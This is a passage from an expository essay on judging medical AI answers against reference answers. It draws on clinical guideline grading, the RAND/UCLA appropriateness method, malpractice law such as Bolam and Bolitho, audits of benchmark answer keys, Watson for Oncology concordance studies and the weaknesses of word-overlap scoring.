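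An answer can also follow a guideline without being defensible for a particular patient. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and trouble keeping up with her pills. One of the pills, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. The diuretic furosemide, which she took for the swelling, was lowering her potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and both her heart and the swelling improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, produced a plan labelled "guideline-directed" that raised the furosemide and added more drugs. The plan suits heart failure in general, but a doctor who had spotted the side effect could not justify it for her. Kaul and Khurshid picked the case to make this point, so it doesn't show how often such plans go wrong.

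### Strong and conditional recommendations

Many guideline panels grade their advice with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The panel rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, then weighs the benefits and harms of one option against those of a named alternative. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt and colleagues (2025) tell panels to begin with evidence about what patients value, and to decide the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. A pill that shortened a cold by ten minutes would fall short of that difference, however good the trials. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary considerations.

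A panel makes a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, or the reverse, and normally only when its certainty in the evidence is high or moderate. When certainty is low, it makes a conditional recommendation, except in special circumstances, usually emergencies. For example, a panel may strongly recommend reversing a blood thinner in a patient who is bleeding into the brain, even on weak evidence, because the patient may die without it.

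Strong and conditional recommendations imply different things about the option not recommended. A table in the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline*, which covers failing lung transplants, explains the difference. All or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but "a substantial number would not", and the clinician should set aside time to find out which choice fits the patient. The American *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (2025), on coming off a group of sedatives, uses "clinicians should" for a strong recommendation and "clinicians can consider" for a conditional one, for which the correct action may depend on the patient's values.

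A panel that makes a conditional recommendation accepts that the alternative is defensible for some patients, but not that every other option is. Under the American pneumonia panel's conditional advice on shorter courses, for example, five days of antibiotics is still defensible, but three weeks is not. Panels often make a recommendation conditional because patients want different things, so the doctor should not choose on the patient's behalf.

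### Nine experts and a nine-point scale

Guidelines leave many situations out. In the 1980s researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a way to judge specific ones, mainly to find out how many operations were unnecessary. The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method works as follows:

1. Researchers review the evidence and write a long list of precise scenarios, such as a bypass operation for a patient with a given pattern of blocked arteries, symptoms and test results.
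2. A panel, typically of nine experts from different specialties, rates each scenario privately from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), leaving cost aside.
3. The panel meets. Each member sees their own ratings beside the spread of everyone's, the group discusses the differences, and all rate again. Nobody has to reach consensus.
4. The researchers take the median, which is the middle rating when they put all nine in order. A median of 7 to 9 makes the treatment "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate".
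5. If at least three members rate in the 1–3 range and at least three in the 7–9 range, the panel disagrees, and the treatment counts as uncertain whatever the median.

Suppose the ratings are 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The median is 7 and only two members rated below 4, so the treatment is appropriate. If the member who gave a 5 changes it to a 3, the median is still 7, but three members now think the harms outweigh the benefits and five think the benefits outweigh the harms, so that one change makes the treatment uncertain.

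The method suits questions with several good answers because the panel rates each treatment separately. Surgery and watchful waiting can both be appropriate for the same man, which makes both defensible. A panel can then rate whether an appropriate treatment is also necessary, meaning that a doctor would be wrong not to offer it. Omitting any other appropriate treatment is not an error. The uncertain band is harder to use because it mixes treatments that split the panel into two camps, one of which is ready to argue for the treatment, with treatments that all nine experts rated 5, which none of them is ready to argue for.

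The result also depends on who sits on the panel. Peters cites research in which heart specialists who perform invasive procedures recommended them far more often than those who don't. When Shekelle and colleagues (1998) gave three panels the same scenarios, the panels agreed only moderately on which operations were overused.

### Clinical equipoise

In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that a doctor may ethically let chance decide a patient's treatment in a trial when expert clinicians honestly disagree, as a profession, about which treatment is better. He called this condition "clinical equipoise". The usual standard required the doctor to be perfectly undecided between the two treatments, but hardly any doctor is, and a single striking case would be enough to create a preference. Under Freedman's standard, a surgeon who firmly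 prefers one operation can still enrol patients, knowing that colleagues whose judgement the surgeon respects prefer the other.

A clinician's confidence in one answer doesn't make a rival answer wrong. A specialist who writes "amoxicillin" as a reference answer may be sure of it and still recognise that a colleague would prescribe doxycycline for good reasons. A good trial ends equipoise, the state in which experts reasonably disagree about which treatment is better, by producing evidence that ought to bring them to agree. After that, there may be only one defensible answer.

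Equipoise is a state of opinion, though, and a whole profession can be confident without good grounds. For much of the twentieth century surgeons treated breast cancer by radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the chest muscles beneath it. Peters writes that their certainty about its benefits held up trials for decades. There was almost no equipoise in those years, even though no sound evidence supported the operation.

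### Bolam and Bolitho

Courts have to decide whether a doctor's choice was acceptable when other doctors would have chosen differently. The English test comes from a 1957 case. John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for depression that passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, did not have staff hold him down and did not warn him of the risk. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, an account by a British organisation that defends doctors, one psychiatrist called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", while others said that Bolam's doctor had acted properly. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if another body disagrees, and Bolam lost the case.

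In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added a condition in *Bolitho*. Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old in hospital with breathing trouble, had two bad episodes, and the doctor the nurses called failed to come. Half an hour after the second episode his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died. A tube in his windpipe would have prevented the cardiac arrest, but the judge accepted that the doctor would not have inserted one even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving the tube out would have been acceptable. Five experts said any competent doctor would have inserted it, and three said the boy's symptoms didn't justify it.

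The judge had doubts about the three experts but declined to substitute his own view for theirs, and the family lost. The House of Lords agreed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court can reject expert opinion only if it "cannot be logically supported at all". The three experts' opinion had logical support, partly because inserting the tube meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which has its own risks. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a commentary on the case, criticises how small the judge's role had become. In any other kind of trial, a judge would decide which experts were more convincing.

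In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Neil McCulloch, who died at 39 with inflammation and fluid around his heart. His family argued that the cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. One expert said that doctors usually prescribe it even to patients without pain, to reduce the inflammation and therefore the fluid. Another saw no benefit for a patient who wasn't in pain, and noted McCulloch's stomach trouble. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable or illogical, so the cardiologist was not negligent.

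The Supreme Court illustrated the rule with a diagnosis for which responsible doctors support ten treatments. If the treating doctor judges only four of them reasonable for the patient, and other responsible doctors support that judgment, the doctor must explain all four, not just the one they prefer. The doctor must also explain the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. The doctor need not mention the other six, even though another doctor could defensibly recommend them.

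### The American restatement

American courts traditionally judged care by what doctors customarily do. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements summarise and modernise the law; courts often cite them but don't have to follow them. Section 5 defines the standard as the care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) lists the relevant circumstances: the patient's condition and characteristics, the knowledge and treatments available at the time, local resources, any differences in professional standards between groups of providers, and whatever the provider promised.

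Under the new wording, the standard is the care doctors regard as competent rather than the care they usually give. Peters, who advised the restatement's drafters, quotes a comment in the draft that "it should be no defense" that many others give similarly deficient care. The drafters did not want to go as far as *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which they call anomalous. In that case, the Washington Supreme Court held an eye doctor negligent for not testing a 32-year-old woman who went blind from glaucoma. Eye doctors didn't routinely test people under 40 at the time, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease.

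Under Section 6, a doctor who followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can use that as sufficient evidence of acceptable care, though the patient can rebut it, but a patient who shows only that the doctor departed from a guideline has not proved negligence. Mark Hall, one of the three law professors who drafted the restatement, gives an example in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026). A doctor tells a low-risk woman that she doesn't need a mammogram every year, in line with the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends one every two years. Twenty months after her last scan, she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. The Task Force's recommendation is enough to let a jury find for the doctor. The patient may point out that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly scans, but without an expert to support her claim, that doesn't prove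 the doctor was negligent.

Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, lawyers who represent patients, object that this gives doctors an unfair advantage. Hall replies that a patient has to show that the doctor met no acceptable standard. Meeting one standard is therefore strong evidence for the doctor, but missing one proves little when there may be others. This reasoning holds as long as the guideline is a good one. Courts may take time to adopt it, and in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many to keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

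### Why several answers deserve credit

The argument for crediting more than one answer has three premises.

The evidence often leaves more than one option open. One option may still be slightly better, but a test can't fairly mark people down for not knowing a difference that nobody has measured. Where the options trade one harm against another, as lumpectomy and mastectomy do, the better choice depends on the patient.

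One premise is that competent clinicians choose among the open options for reasons they can state. It is weaker as a description of doctors in general, because many choose by habit and some have money at stake. It has to hold for the particular options listed as defensible, so each needs a stated reason, not just a count of the doctors who chose it.

A benchmark score should measure how good a system's medical judgement is, so a justified answer should not lose marks. If the reference answer is "amoxicillin" and the system loses a mark for a well-founded "doxycycline", the score partly measures whether the system shares the question writer's preferences. A hospital may have good reason to want everyone to follow one protocol, but then the question should name the protocol.

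If the premises hold for a question, a fair score gives credit to each of the open answers, though not necessarily equal credit. Whether an answer that 90% of experts prefer should earn more than one that 10% prefer is a separate problem.

Kaul and Khurshid worry that an AI system grounded in guidelines will produce reasoning that is "merely defensible rather than accurate", and they want developers to train and test systems on what happened to real patients. Where such data show that one option works better, the list of defensible answers should shrink, so the two approaches don't conflict in those cases. But because the test relies on doctors' opinions, a system would lose marks for working out something true that no body of clinicians yet accepted.

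### Whether this excuses anything some doctor does

Some doctor will support almost any answer, so a test that accepted every answer a doctor supports would be worthless. The *Bolitho* condition therefore requires that the reasoning behind an answer also survive scrutiny.

Two court cases show that an answer can have expert support and still not be defensible. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor knew that a patient's septic spots contained bacteria that could cause blood poisoning, but didn't prescribe penicillin. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same. The court still found him negligent, because the danger was grave, the precaution was cheap and easy, and the reasons for skipping it did not stand up to analysis. In *Marriott* (1998), summarised in CMS's *Expert witness*, a family doctor examined a man three days after a head injury, found nothing abnormal and prescribed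 painkillers. Two days later surgeons found bleeding inside the man's skull, and he was left severely disabled. Experts supported the family doctor, but the judge held that there was no logical basis for leaving a small risk of catastrophe unchecked when a hospital could have investigated it, and the doctor lost on appeal.

Judges rarely reject medical opinion in this way, because they have no medical training. Doctors writing a benchmark do have that training, so they can check whether the supporters of each proposed answer have dealt with the best evidence against it, and remove the answer if they haven't. A benchmark can reasonably set a higher standard than the courts do, since a low score does not end a doctor's career.

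### Four hard cases

A superseded guideline does not become defensible just because many doctors still follow it, since Peters reports that doctors can take as long as a decade to adopt a better practice. Its defensibility depends on the evidence behind the change, which is why a five-day pneumonia course is still defensible and keeping peanuts from high-risk babies is not. An answer that follows an old recommendation also needs a current reason for doing so. Kaul and Khurshid criticise an OpenEvidence answer that relied on guidelines from 2018 and passed over the patient's more precise laboratory results, without mentioning that newer guidelines might treat those results differently.

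When the best drug is unavailable, the next-best drug is defensible only if it is good enough for the patient; otherwise, sending the patient elsewhere may be the better answer. In 2023 the United States ran short of the long-acting penicillin injection used for syphilis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked doctors to save it for pregnant women and babies born with the infection, and to treat most other patients with doxycycline. Doxycycline was therefore defensible for a man with early syphilis at a clinic without penicillin. A pregnant woman's doctor still had to find penicillin, because it is the only recommended treatment that protects the baby.

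English law sets no minimum size for a responsible body of medical opinion. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted about 11 spinal specialists, among more than 1,000 surgeons, as one. What a small group can claim should depend on its evidence. Kaul and Khurshid discuss a woman of 28 who had been in hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis and who carried a variant in the gene behind cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, outside its approved uses, and the pancreatitis resolved. Some research linked the gene to unexplained pancreatitis, but it was far from conclusive. A reply that suggested ivacaftor as an uncertain option and gave that reasoning would be defensible, but one that promised it would work would not be, even though it did. When Kaul and Khurshid had an AI model check the answers against the drug's official label, the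 model accepted "ineffective" as correct.

A treatment can stay popular after trials have refuted it. Surgeons long treated painful, arthritic knees by washing out the joint and trimming the damaged cartilage through a small incision. Moseley and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 180 patients to have the operation, a washout alone, or a sham procedure in which surgeons only cut the skin. Neither real procedure reduced pain or improved movement more than the sham did. Many surgeons kept operating, and in 2017 an international panel strongly recommended against such surgery for nearly all patients with worn knees. Under *Bolam* alone, a surgeon could have defended the operation by pointing to thousands of colleagues who performed it. Under *Bolitho* and the restatement that isn't enough, and a benchmark should give the answer no credit unless its supporters can explain why the trials don't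 apply. For example, a patient whose knee has locked and won't straighten has a different problem from the patients in Moseley's trial, and surgery may be the right answer.

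## What a mismatch with the reference shows

Reference-based evaluation doesn't check whether an answer is defensible. It checks whether the answer matches a stored one, and counts a mismatch as an error. That inference needs three premises:

1. The reference answer is right.
2. The reference answer is the only right answer.
3. The matcher, meaning whatever compares the two answers (a word-overlap measure, an LLM judge or a person), recognises when they mean the same thing.

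A mismatch is an error when all three hold. If any one fails, the answer may still be wrong, but the mismatch doesn't prove it. In the pneumonia question, neither "doxycycline" nor "ciprofloxacin" matches "amoxicillin". Only the guidelines show that an American doctor could defend doxycycline but would struggle to defend ciprofloxacin.

A mismatch is also weaker evidence against a strong system than against a weak one. Suppose a benchmark's flaws make it mark 10% of good answers wrong. A system that gives 50 good answers to 100 questions has five of them marked wrong, so five of its 55 mismatches (9%) are undeserved. A system that gives 90 good answers has nine marked wrong, so nine of its 19 mismatches (47%) are undeserved.

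*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used an automatic checker to compare claims in AI answers with a collection of guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). The researchers then audited 606 claims that the checker had marked as contradicting the guidelines.

| What the audit found | Claims | Share | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
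| The claim does contradict the guidelines | 284 | 47% | None |
| The claim agrees with the guidelines and the checker misjudged it | 235 | 39% | The matcher recognises sameness |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guidelines don't directly contradict it | 50 | 8% | The reference is the only right answer |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% | The reference is the only right answer |

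Fewer than half of the 606 mismatches were real errors. Many were the same claim repeated across runs, and when the researchers grouped the repeats, 59 of 160 distinct claims (37%) were real errors. Even that share may be a little high, because under the audit's definitions, a claim that followed American advice in direct conflict with the European guideline would probably count as a real error, though an American cardiologist could defend it.

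The matcher caused most of the false alarms here, and it fails most typically when an answer gives more detail than the reference. The other two premises can be false even when the matcher makes no errors.

### How often the reference is wrong

Examination keys are among the best-checked references in medical testing. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Google team checked the keys of MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, while testing its medical model Med-Gemini. Eighteen American primary care physicians went through all 1,273 questions in the US test set, with at least three doctors on each. Each doctor first answered the question, choosing more than one option if several seemed right, and reported any missing information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. The doctor then saw the official key and could change the answer. A final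 answer that left out the keyed option counted as a vote that the key was wrong, and one that included more than one option counted as a vote that the question was ambiguous.

To account for chance in which doctors had rated each question, the researchers drew committees of three at random 1,000 times and counted a fault only when all three members agreed on it. On average, 2.9% of questions had a wrong answer key, 0.7% were ambiguous and 3.8% lacked information. Removing the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to 91.8%.

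When two votes out of three were enough to exclude a question, the score rose to 92.9%, but the researchers discarded up to a fifth of the test. Med-Gemini had missed about 113 questions, and at least 70 of those misses remained after this looser filter. Most of the model's mismatches on MedQA, an exam written by professionals, were therefore probably real mistakes.

The share of wrong keys is less certain than it looks, because the doctors' answers changed substantially once they saw the key. Two doctors' answers to the same question overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the key, and by about 75% afterwards. Some doctors will have recognised a fact they had forgotten, but others may have deferred to the official answer, which would hide some wrong keys and a good deal of ambiguity. The share could also be too high, because three generalists could reject a key that a specialist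 would uphold. These doctors answered questions from many specialties in about four minutes each, without instructions to look anything up. Saab and colleagues thought it "largely unclear" whether questions that ask for the "best" next step have only one best option.

Stronger models now offer a cheaper way to find doubtful keys. *From Small to Large* (2026) ran twelve models on a set of medical exam questions and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 of the keys, mostly for questions on which the leading models disagreed or which all twelve had missed. The auditor saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then re-examined all 136 objections, and 125 stood.

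On 94 questions, no model matched the answer key, but at least eight models agreed on the same other answer. The objection to the key was upheld for 59 of these, and for 45 the reviewer independently arrived at the models' answer. This suggests problems with the key, but models learn from much the same text and can share a mistake, so the researchers released the disputed questions for clinicians to review.

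Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the ranking of the twelve. A few bad reference answers can make every system look worse than it is without making comparisons between them unfair.

Software-generated references can be far worse. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes a 400-question test about 43 hospital patients, with questions such as whether a condition is current or how a patient's medication changed between admissions. A language-processing program produced most of the reference answers from the patients' notes, and doctors had corrected only 54. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 of the questions, reading the replies that two versions of an AI system gave to each, which produced 241 records. The reference was fully correct in 44% of the records, wrong in 29.5%, and in need of revision in 19.5%.

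Many of the errors had simple causes. When a note recorded a "history of" heart failure, the program treated the disease as over, but doctors normally use the phrase for a chronic illness that the patient still has. On questions about changes in treatment, it confused drugs given in hospital with drugs patients went home on, and none of the 31 audited references in that category was fully correct.

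Stinard also built the system under test, so he had an interest in finding fault with references that lowered its score. But two outside physicians who rated a 100-item subset found defects in even more of the references, 61% to 64%. By Stinard's own judgement, the keyword matcher that scored the test wrongly failed 97 answers and wrongly passed 13. He traced 63% of the wrongly failed answers to errors in the reference. A reader who took the benchmark's score at face value would have blamed the AI system for many of the reference program's mistakes.

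Some reference answers are wrong because the question has no answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate clinical scores from a patient's notes. It describes reference answers that took the wrong facts from the notes or combined the facts wrongly, and questions that could not be answered from the notes. For the unanswerable questions, the researchers suggest changing the reference to "N/A", so that a model earns the mark by declining to answer, which the original reference would have marked wrong.

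Not every benchmark has this problem. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) is a test built on obstetric and gynaecological records. Three resident doctors who had not helped to build it reviewed 100 of its 1,500 questions and judged 96 of the reference answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. But they saw the reference answer while they judged it, and the MedQA doctors' change of opinion suggests that this makes agreement more likely. The residents also rated how clear and meaningful each question was, but they were not asked directly whether another option was equally good, so a benchmark can do well in this kind of review and still mark good answers wrong.

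### When several answers are right

The obvious remedy is to store several reference answers and give a reply its highest score against any of them, so that matching one is enough. Averaging the scores would penalize correct replies. If the references were "amoxicillin" and "doxycycline", a model that correctly replied "amoxicillin" would score 1 against the first and 0 against the second, for an average of 0.5.

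Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, measured how much difference this makes. Their benchmark, BRIE, contains 508 questions a doctor might ask about a patient's past records when admitting the patient to hospital. An AI model wrote the questions and reference answers from Stanford patients' records, and physicians checked them. To mark a reply, a second model splits it and the reference into single facts. Recall is the share of the reference's facts that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the reply's facts that appear in the reference.

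The researchers sampled 100 questions, generated other interpretations of each, and wrote a reference answer for every interpretation with the same kind of AI generator. Four board-certified physicians reviewed the results. An interpretation was valid if it narrowed the question, for example to a time frame, a clinical focus or a format, and its answer also correctly answered the original question. Of the 100 questions, 87 had at least one further valid interpretation, and the average was 3.18.

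When the researchers scored each reply against the valid reference that suited it best, average recall rose by 0.12 (a relative gain of 31%) and precision by 0.14 (45%). The best and worst systems kept their places, but some in between moved. One configuration of the Chinese model Kimi went from tenth to fourth on recall. Using several references can therefore affect the choice between mid-ranked systems even when the top system stays the same.

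Using a single reference could have lowered the systems' scores by at most the size of these gains. Choosing the best match can raise a score but never lower it, and Cahoon and colleagues call it the most optimistic way to score. A narrower reference also tends to contain fewer facts, which makes it easier to cover completely.

One of their examples shows the risk. A patient arrived with stomach pain, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked about earlier pancreatitis, listed episodes from December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two more recent admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. If each admission counts as one fact, recall is two out of four, or 0.5, but it would be 1 against a reference that covered only confirmed episodes. Listing only confirmed episodes is a valid interpretation of the question, yet the researchers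 point out that leaving out the later admissions could mislead the doctor about the cause of the new pain.

BRIE's extra references are also different readings of a question about one patient's past, not rival treatments, so the figure of 87 in 100 doesn't measure how many treatment questions have several defensible answers. The study does show that a good answer can lose a substantial part of its score because the writer of the reference read the question differently.

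Even when a treatment question has a list of references, a defensible answer missing from the list still fails. Adding references also increases the risk that one of them is wrong. If each reference independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a question with one reference has a 5% chance of rewarding a bad answer, while a question with four has a chance of about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Longer lists therefore need more careful checking.

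### Watson and the tumour boards

Doctors have already scored one AI system, IBM's Watson for Oncology, against several different sets of reference answers, although they did not set out to do so. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the program, which IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s. A doctor entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

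Hospitals tested Watson by concordance, the share of cases in which it recommended the same treatment as the hospital's own tumour board. A tumour board is a group of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists who agree on a plan for each patient. A case usually counted as concordant if the board's choice fell into either of Watson's first two groups. The reference answer was therefore the local board's decision.

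Fierce Biotech reported 2017 results in which Watson's recommendations matched those of the board at Manipal hospital in Bangalore in 96% of lung cancer cases. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea, they matched in 49% of stomach cancer cases. These figures measure concordance, not accuracy, so they don't show that Watson was better at lung cancer than at stomach cancer. The Korean investigators attributed the difference to each country using some drugs that the other did not, and IBM's Andrew Norden said that the program needed adapting to each country. IBM had products to sell, but the details from Incheon largely support this explanation.

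Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients with Advanced Gastric Cancer*, compared the board's choices with Watson's advice for 65 patients at the same hospital. The board's choice was among Watson's "recommended" treatments in 27 cases (41.5%), and the count rose to 57 (87.7%) when "for consideration" treatments were included. Only the scoring rule differed. Watson had listed the board's treatment as a reasonable alternative in 30 of the 38 cases that counted as mismatches under the stricter rule.

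Choi and colleagues sorted the 38 by cause:

- In 19 cases, the patient had already had surgery to remove the tumour and the board chose S-1, the tablet that is routine in Korea but not in the United States. Watson preferred chemotherapy with radiotherapy for 13 of these patients and a different drug combination for the other six.
- In 11 cases, the cancer had spread and the tumour made too much of a protein called HER2. Watson and the board chose different chemotherapy combinations, and Korea's national insurance did not cover some of those that Watson suggested.
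- Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial.
- Three refused a drug that insurance did not cover.
- In two cases, Watson had not taken account of the patient's medical history. One patient had responded well to a drug combination before, so the board gave it again, while Watson suggested something new.

Those last two look like real failures by Watson. The others mostly reflect where the patient lived, what insurance paid for and what the patient wanted, and a New York specialist who moved to Incheon would have had to change many of the same plans. Doctors elsewhere had similar reasons for not following Watson's advice. *Physicians’ Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani et al., 2022) reports that oncologists in Mexico objected to the cost of Watson's suggestions and to conflicts with Mexican guidelines, while those in Thailand preferred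 guidelines from countries other than the United States.

High concordance is just as hard to interpret. Emani and colleagues, whose work IBM funded, state that concordance studies measure agreement with decisions made in practice, which may or may not be based on evidence. An Indian tumour board changed its plan in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing Watson's information, and in about 75 of those (55%) the reason was recent evidence for a newer treatment. If the hospital had only counted mismatches, those 75 cases would have counted as errors by Watson, even though the board itself decided that its first answer was out of date. Some doctors may have deferred to the machine, but the board did have published evidence to look at.

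### Whether patients lived longer when Watson agreed

The strongest reason to take concordance seriously would be that it predicts how patients fare. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (2020), Tian, Liu and colleagues compared Watson's advice with the treatment that 235 stomach cancer patients had received from a hospital team in Qingdao, China. The two were concordant in 128 cases (54.5%). Those patients survived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the other 107. After the researchers adjusted for cancer stage, HER2 status and how abnormal the tumour cells looked, the concordant patients' death rate at any given time was still about 37% of the others'.

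This doesn't show that either Watson's or the team's advice was wrong in the discordant cases. All 235 patients received the team's treatment. In the concordant cases, Watson's advice supported the same treatment, so survival can't show whose advice was better. In the discordant cases, none of the patients received the treatment Watson recommended, so nobody knows whether they would have lived longer on it.

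The discordant patients may well have been sicker to begin with. Only 8% of them had stage 1 or 2 cancer, compared with 21% of the concordant patients. Adjusting for stage should account for much of that difference, but stages are broad, and the researchers did not adjust for general fitness or other illnesses. Doctors also tend to depart from standard plans in difficult cases. For instance, six of the discordant patients took apatinib, which Chinese doctors use for stomach cancer that has spread and kept growing through two earlier lines of treatment. Such patients have a poor outlook on any plan. Among patients with stage 4 cancer, who made up a third of the cases, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

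The size of the survival gap is a reason to doubt that treatment caused most of it. Of the 107 discordant patients, 55 received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Watson did not offer. The researchers consider it a reasonable alternative to capecitabine with oxaliplatin, which Watson did offer, and cite trials in which the two had similar results. If Watson had offered both, concordance would have been 77.9%. Switching between such similar treatments is very unlikely to nearly halve survival, so most of the gap probably came from differences between the patients.

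Watson advised against the team's treatment in only 16 of the 107 discordant cases. In the other 91, the treatment was missing from its options. The study reports one survival figure for all 107, which combines these two groups. To find out whose advice was better, researchers would have to randomly assign patients on whom Watson and the doctors disagreed to one plan or the other. Freedman's condition of equipoise would allow such a trial to compare S-1 with capecitabine, but not to test a plan that ignored a patient's medical history.

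## Answers more specific than the reference

An answer can fail to match a reference simply because it contains more. A system that replies "amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days" to the pneumonia question agrees with the reference answer, "amoxicillin", and adds the dose and length of treatment that a pharmacist would need. Mismatches like this are common, because language models tend to write more than the doctors who supply the references, as they did on the K-QA questions. Specificity is how much detail an answer commits itself to, such as a drug class, a drug, or a drug with a dose. (It has nothing to do with the specificity of a diagnostic test.)

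### Five relations between an answer and a reference

How an answer to a treatment question relates to the reference depends on whether a patient who follows one also follows the other.

| Relation | Does following one mean following the other? | Example, if the reference is "amoxicillin" |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Yes, in both directions | "Amoxil", a brand of amoxicillin |
| More specific | Following the answer means following the reference, but not the reverse | "Amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days"; "amoxicillin 1 g three times daily" |
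| Less specific | Following the reference means following the answer, but not the reverse | "An oral antibiotic" |
| Different option | No, but the answer doesn't rule the reference out | "Doxycycline"; "ciprofloxacin" |
| Contradictory | No, and the answer rules the reference out | "Avoid penicillins" |

None of the five pneumonia answers contradicts the reference. Doxycycline and ciprofloxacin share a row because each is a different drug from the one in the reference. But a different answer contradicts the reference when a question has only one true answer. For example, the nerve that runs through the carpal tunnel can't be both the ulnar nerve and the median nerve.

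The same answer can also be more specific than one reference but not another. If the stored answer were "an oral antibiotic", the other four pneumonia answers would all be more specific than it. An answer can therefore be more specific than a correct reference and still be wrong, as ciprofloxacin would be.

*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to make a text more specific. A writer can use a finer term, such as "San Diego" instead of "California", or add a fact, such as "and set a new record" after "The skateboarder won the competition". In medicine, "amoxicillin" is a finer term than "a penicillin", while "for five days" is an added fact. A grader can set aside an added fact and mark the rest of the answer, but can't do this with a finer term. If the reference is "a penicillin" and the reply is "amoxicillin", the grader has to know whether amoxicillin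 suits the patient.

Length is a poor guide to which of two terms is more specific. When Ellinger and colleagues used word counts to pick the more specific term, they were right 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Their own measure, which places each term in a learned hierarchy, was right 83.8% of the time, but it doesn't assess whether a term is correct.

### What word overlap rewards

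Word-overlap measures count precision and recall in words instead of facts. Researchers usually combine the two into a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is "amoxicillin" and a system answers "amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days", the answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1. Only one of the answer's nine words matches, so precision is 1/9 and F1 is 0.2. If the reference is the nine-word regimen and the system answers "amoxicillin", precision is 1 and recall is 1/9, but F1 is still 0.2. F1 equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, so swapping the texts never changes it, and a reply with too much detail gets the same score as one with too little.

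Storing the full regimen as the reference doesn't solve the problem.

| Answer, if the reference is "amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily for five days" | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin 5000 mg three times daily for five days | 8 | 0.89 |
| Ciprofloxacin 500 mg three times daily for five days | 8 | 0.89 |
| Amoxicillin 500 mg TID for 5 days | 5 | 0.63 |
| Amoxicillin 1 g three times daily | 4 | 0.53 |
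| Amoxicillin | 1 | 0.20 |

The answer with a tenfold overdose and the answer with an unsuitable drug tie for the highest score. Both score higher than the third answer, which gives the correct regimen in a doctor's shorthand. Each word counts equally toward the score, although changing "500" or "amoxicillin" matters far more to the patient than changing "for".

Requiring an exact match would avoid the overdose but reject many good answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQADE, a test built from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each question is a sentence with a gap. Five models filled the gaps, and ten physicians marked the results. The researchers deliberately chose mostly questions on which no model had reproduced the reference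 word for word. On those questions, the physicians still accepted 59% of the answers from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

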